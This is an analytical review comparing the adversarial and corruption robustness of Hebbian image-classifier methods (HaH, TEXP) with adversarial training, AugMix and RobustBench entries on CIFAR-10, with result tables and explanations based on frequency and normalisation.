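These checks would measure how robust the networks are, but not whether Hebbian learning is responsible. To test that, evaluators would have to attack versions trained without the Hebbian objective just as thoroughly. TEXP is the best place to start because both versions already exist. If an adaptive attack lowered the accuracy of both but the Hebbian version stayed clearly more accurate, the difference could be credited to the Hebbian objective. If the gap closed, the objective would only have made adversarial examples harder to find.

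## How do the gains compare with adversarial training, and can the two be combined?

Adversarial training makes a network far more robust than HaH or TEXP does to the kind of attack used in training, and it reduces clean accuracy by about the same amount. Puranik and colleagues tested all three methods, and a combination of TEXP and adversarial training, with VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. For adversarial training they used PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, the same budget as in their ℓ∞ test. They measured accuracy under attack with AutoAttack, and the table gives averages over five runs.

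| Network | Clean | ℓ∞ attack, budget 2/255 | ℓ2 attack, budget 0.25 | ℓ1 attack, budget 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VGG-16 | 92.3% | 10.3% | 13.3% | 10.1% |
| HaH | 87.7% | 20.0% | 26.3% | 30.0% |
| TEXP | 88.3% | 41.5% | 50.9% | 46.5% |
| Adversarial training | 88.0% | 72.8% | 72.6% | 51.3% |
| TEXP with adversarial training | 86.4% | 66.8% | 71.0% | 64.5% |

The ℓ∞ attack made the adversarially trained network misclassify 17% of the images it had classified correctly before they were perturbed, compared with 53% for TEXP and 77% for HaH.

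The ℓ∞ test favours adversarial training because the network was trained on attacks with that exact budget. But adversarial training also beat TEXP by almost 22 points under the ℓ2 attack, which was not used in training. The two attacks overlap, since an ℓ2 change spread evenly over the image stays well within the ℓ∞ limit. The ℓ1 attack is less similar. Its budget would move each pixel value by only a quarter of a step if spread evenly, so the attacker does better to concentrate it, and can push three values across their whole range. Adversarial training led TEXP by less than five points under this attack.

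The usual objection to adversarial training, that it needs too much computation, is weaker at small perturbation budgets. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, point out that at such budgets, training on single-step FGSM examples works as well as training on PGD examples and only doubles the computation of ordinary training. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a wide residual network trained with FGSM kept 74.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255. HaH is slower to train than a network trained with FGSM and much less robust. TEXP is faster to train, adding only about 40% to ordinary training time.

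### Adding TEXP to adversarial training

Adding a TEXP layer to the adversarially trained network raised accuracy by 13.2 points under the ℓ1 attack, but lowered it by 6.1 points under the ℓ∞ attack, 1.6 under the ℓ2 attack and 1.7 on clean images. The combined network is therefore less robust to the attack it was trained on, but its accuracy varies less across attacks. The gap between its best and worst norms is 6.5 points, compared with 21.6 for adversarial training alone.

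The better network depends on what the attacker can do. If the attacker can choose any of the three norms for each image, accuracy can't exceed the lowest score in the network's row, which is 51.3% for adversarial training and 64.5% for the combination. Actual accuracy may be lower, because different attacks can fool the network on different images. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes a framework for automated robustness testing, also argues for testing with several norms, on the grounds that a single one can hide a network's worst failures.

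TEXP helped adversarially trained networks against ℓ1 attacks but not ℓ2 attacks, both of which were absent from training. The evidence that it helps adversarial training generalise to new attacks is therefore limited to the ℓ1 norm. A network trained on adversarial examples from all three norms would be a useful further baseline.

Puranik and colleagues don't explain the loss under the ℓ∞ attack. They kept the TEXP settings chosen for clean training and expect tuning them would improve the results. Another possibility is that TEXP's threshold interferes with the gradients that PGD needs, so the network trains on weaker adversarial examples, as probably happened with k-winners-take-all. Repeating the training with a gradual threshold in the gradient calculation would test this.

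Changing a network's activations does not always reduce robustness to the training attack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes A3, a non-Hebbian method that researchers can add to adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, A3 raised a ResNet-18's accuracy against an ensemble of attacks by 4.99% and modestly reduced its clean accuracy.

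No published result combines HaH with adversarial training, although Cekic and colleagues called this a natural next step in 2022.

### The usual test allows changes four times larger

Researchers usually compare defences on RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers under AutoAttack. According to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), the most commonly reported RobustBench test uses CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. That is four times the budget in the HaH and TEXP experiments.

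Robust accuracy drops sharply at larger perturbation budgets, even in networks trained for them. With the best training method in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, it fell from 76.1% at 2/255 to 62.1% at 4/255 and 42.4% at 8/255. Clean accuracy also fell, from 89.0% to 79.8%. Plain FGSM training, which takes less computation, worked well at 2/255 but left the network with 0% robust accuracy at 8/255, so it is not reliable at the larger budget.

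We found no results for HaH or TEXP at 8/255. HaH's accuracy would probably be close to zero, because the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that changed its prediction averaged less than 1.5/255. TEXP is harder to predict, but it already misclassifies more than half of the test images at 2/255.

The best network on RobustBench keeps 73.71% accuracy at 8/255 and classifies 93.68% of clean images correctly. It dates from 2024, and Bunzel (2026) reported in *VanillaBench* in July 2026 that the ranking had no newer models. The network is much larger than VGG-16 and was trained with an additional 300 million synthetic images, so a fairer comparison for a Hebbian VGG-16 would be a ResNet-18 trained without synthetic images. The best of these keeps 52.48% accuracy at 8/255.

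None of the 98 defences in the ranking is Hebbian. The most similar is k-winners-take-all, combined with adversarial training. Its accuracy was 18.50% under AutoAttack, but further attacks, including a query-only attack with 30 restarts, reduced this to 7.40%.

*MeanSparse* (2024), a more recent entry, also suppresses small activations. It starts with an adversarially trained network and removes small variations around each feature's average value. The table shows its effect on two leading networks at 8/255. The adapted attack in the last column replaces the new operation with a smoother approximation when it calculates gradients.

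| Network | Original network, best known attack | With small variations removed, AutoAttack | With small variations removed, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |

Under AutoAttack, the operation appeared to produce gains of 1.0 to 1.6 points, but under the adapted attack, both networks were less robust than the originals. TEXP's threshold could produce the same kind of false gain, so its 13-point improvement under the ℓ1 attack needs a similar check.

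Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy more at the larger budget. Bunzel compared the CIFAR-10 networks trained for 8/255 with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture, and found them 7.6 points less accurate on average. For VGG-16 at 2/255, the loss was 4.2 points. Nobody has demonstrated a Hebbian method that works at 8/255 without this loss of clean accuracy, although one would be valuable.

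### Common corruptions

The comparison looks better for HaH when the damage to the image is not adversarial. Cekic and colleagues tested an ordinary VGG-16, a HaH network and a VGG-16 adversarially trained at 8/255 on 16 kinds of corruption from CIFAR-10-C. They don't state the severity, but their figures are close to those Puranik and colleagues later reported for the highest level. The noise, blur and "other" rows in this table are averages of the published scores.

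| Corruption | Ordinary VGG-16 | Adversarial training, 8/255 | HaH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (4 kinds) | 36.4% | 71.2% | 60.0% |
| Blur (4 kinds) | 49.7% | 69.1% | 65.3% |
| Fog | 64.5% | 29.7% | 63.3% |
| Low contrast | 23.0% | 18.0% | 76.3% |
| Other (6 kinds) | 69.4% | 66.9% | 73.9% |
| Average of all 16 | 53.0% | 63.1% | 67.7% |

HaH's overall lead of 4.6 points over adversarial training comes mostly from one corruption, low contrast. Without it, the lead shrinks to 1.0 point, and without fog as well, adversarial training leads by 1.3 points. Adversarial training did better on nine of the 16 kinds of corruption, including every kind of noise and blur. HaH did slightly worse than the ordinary network on fog, brightness changes and elastic distortion, although Cekic and colleagues write that it consistently improves robustness to all sorts of corruptions.

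The budget of 8/255 also puts adversarial training at a disadvantage here. Kireev and colleagues found that ResNet-18 networks averaged 74.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C with ordinary training, 82.7% with adversarial training at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, and only 73.8% at 8/255. Large budgets reduce clean accuracy, which also lowers accuracy on corrupted images. In the HaH comparison, the adversarially trained network classified only 78.7% of clean images correctly, 8.6 points below HaH.

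With a smaller training budget of 2/255, HaH loses its lead. These figures from Puranik and colleagues cover 19 kinds of corruption.

| Network | Average, all severities | Worst kind, all severities | Average, highest severity | Worst kind, highest severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaH | 77.0% | 59.6% | 67.8% | 49.1% |
| TEXP | 80.4% | 73.7% | 72.6% | 52.4% |
| Adversarial training, 2/255 | 79.4% | 50.5% | 70.6% | 17.6% |
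| TEXP with adversarial training | 80.4% | 67.7% | 74.0% | 37.1% |

Adversarial training still leads HaH by 68.8% to 66.6% on the original 16 kinds of corruption, at the highest severity and in a single run, so the three extra kinds do not explain the reversal. HaH keeps a clear advantage only on the worst kind of corruption, while TEXP beats adversarial training on both the average and the worst kind.

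### Why contrast and fog are different

Lowering the budget does not cure adversarial training's weakness on fog and contrast. Kireev and colleagues also trained networks with ℓ2 attacks of different sizes, with these results on CIFAR-10-C:

| ℓ2 budget in training | Gaussian noise | Fog | Low contrast | Average of 15 kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | 88.5% | 76.4% | 74.6% |
| 0.01 | 59.6% | 86.7% | 72.3% | 78.2% |
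| 0.1 | 83.4% | 77.5% | 63.5% | 83.4% |
| 0.5 | 83.8% | 61.5% | 50.5% | 79.4% |
| 1 | 78.4% | 54.1% | 44.0% | 73.7% |

Even the smallest budget reduced accuracy on fog and low contrast, while accuracy on noise rose steeply.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, attribute this trade-off to spatial frequency. Fine detail in an image has a high frequency, and gradual changes across the image have a low one. Adversarial training makes a network rely less on fine detail, which noise disturbs, and more on gradual changes, which fog and low contrast disturb. To test this, they added noise of equal strength at different frequencies. An ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as an adversarially trained one when the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, but the adversarially trained network did much better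 with high-frequency noise.

Frequency is not a complete explanation, however. Yin and colleagues also trained a network on random noise with the same frequencies as fog, and its accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%.

HaH's success on low-contrast images probably owes much to its divisive normalisation. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) describes this operation as a way of reducing sensitivity to changes that multiply contrast. Lowering an image's contrast moves every pixel towards the average colour m:

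x′ = c x + (1 − c) m

where c is between 0 and 1. A filter whose weights add up to zero for each colour, such as an edge detector, ignores the uniform term (1 − c)m, so its response simply shrinks by the factor c.

HaH's normalisation cancels the factor c, but batch normalisation does not, because it subtracts a stored mean and divides by a stored standard deviation. If both were 0.5 and c were 0.2, a response of 2.0 would shrink to 0.4, and its normalised output would fall from 3.0 to −0.2.

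The cancellation is only partial in a real network, because some filters respond to overall brightness and so keep the uniform term. The results on fog provide some support for this explanation. Fog adds an uneven haze that rescaling can't remove, and HaH did no better on it than the ordinary network.

But scale invariance can't be the only way to resist low contrast, since TEXP lacks it and still reached 66.0% at the highest severity. TEXP's threshold may help because it compares each filter's outputs across the image, so when the differences between those outputs all shrink together, roughly the same locations pass. Testing the batch-normalised version of HaH on low-contrast images would show how much divisive normalisation contributes, but Cekic and colleagues tested it only on clean, noisy and adversarial images.

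### Combining methods against corruptions

TEXP recovers some of the accuracy that adversarial training loses on low-contrast images. In a single run at the highest corruption severity, adding TEXP to adversarial training raised accuracy from 18.3% to 52.9% on low contrast and from 33.2% to 39.0% on fog. TEXP alone reached 66.0% and 51.8%, so combining it with adversarial training lowered its accuracy on both corruptions, although it made TEXP more resistant to attack.

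On corrupted images, the best combination of TEXP and adversarial training used the TEXP variant in which all the responses in the layer compete in one softmax. With the balanced objective, its accuracy averaged 84.1% over all severities and 78.6% on the worst kind of corruption, compared with 79.1% and 51.4% for adversarial training alone in the same test. Its accuracy on clean images was also higher, at 89.0% against 87.8%. These results come from single runs, and this variant is slower because it has to sort activations.

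If corruption is the only concern, data augmentation is a stronger competitor than adversarial training. AugMix, which trains a network on random mixtures of distorted images, gave an ordinary VGG-16 an average accuracy of 83.6% on corrupted images and 93.0% on clean ones, both higher than TEXP's. Adding TEXP to AugMix left the average on corrupted images unchanged, but raised accuracy on the worst kind of corruption from 65.1% to 77.3%, and accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack from 13.6% to 42.5%. It also lowered clean accuracy by about four points.

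The two leading entries in RobustBench's separate ranking for CIFAR-10-C average 92.78% on corrupted images, about 12 points more than TEXP. Both use a newer architecture than VGG-16, and one is an ensemble of several networks, so the gap does not measure the effect of the training methods alone. The other, NoisyMix, combines data augmentation with noise added during training and classifies 96.73% of clean images correctly.
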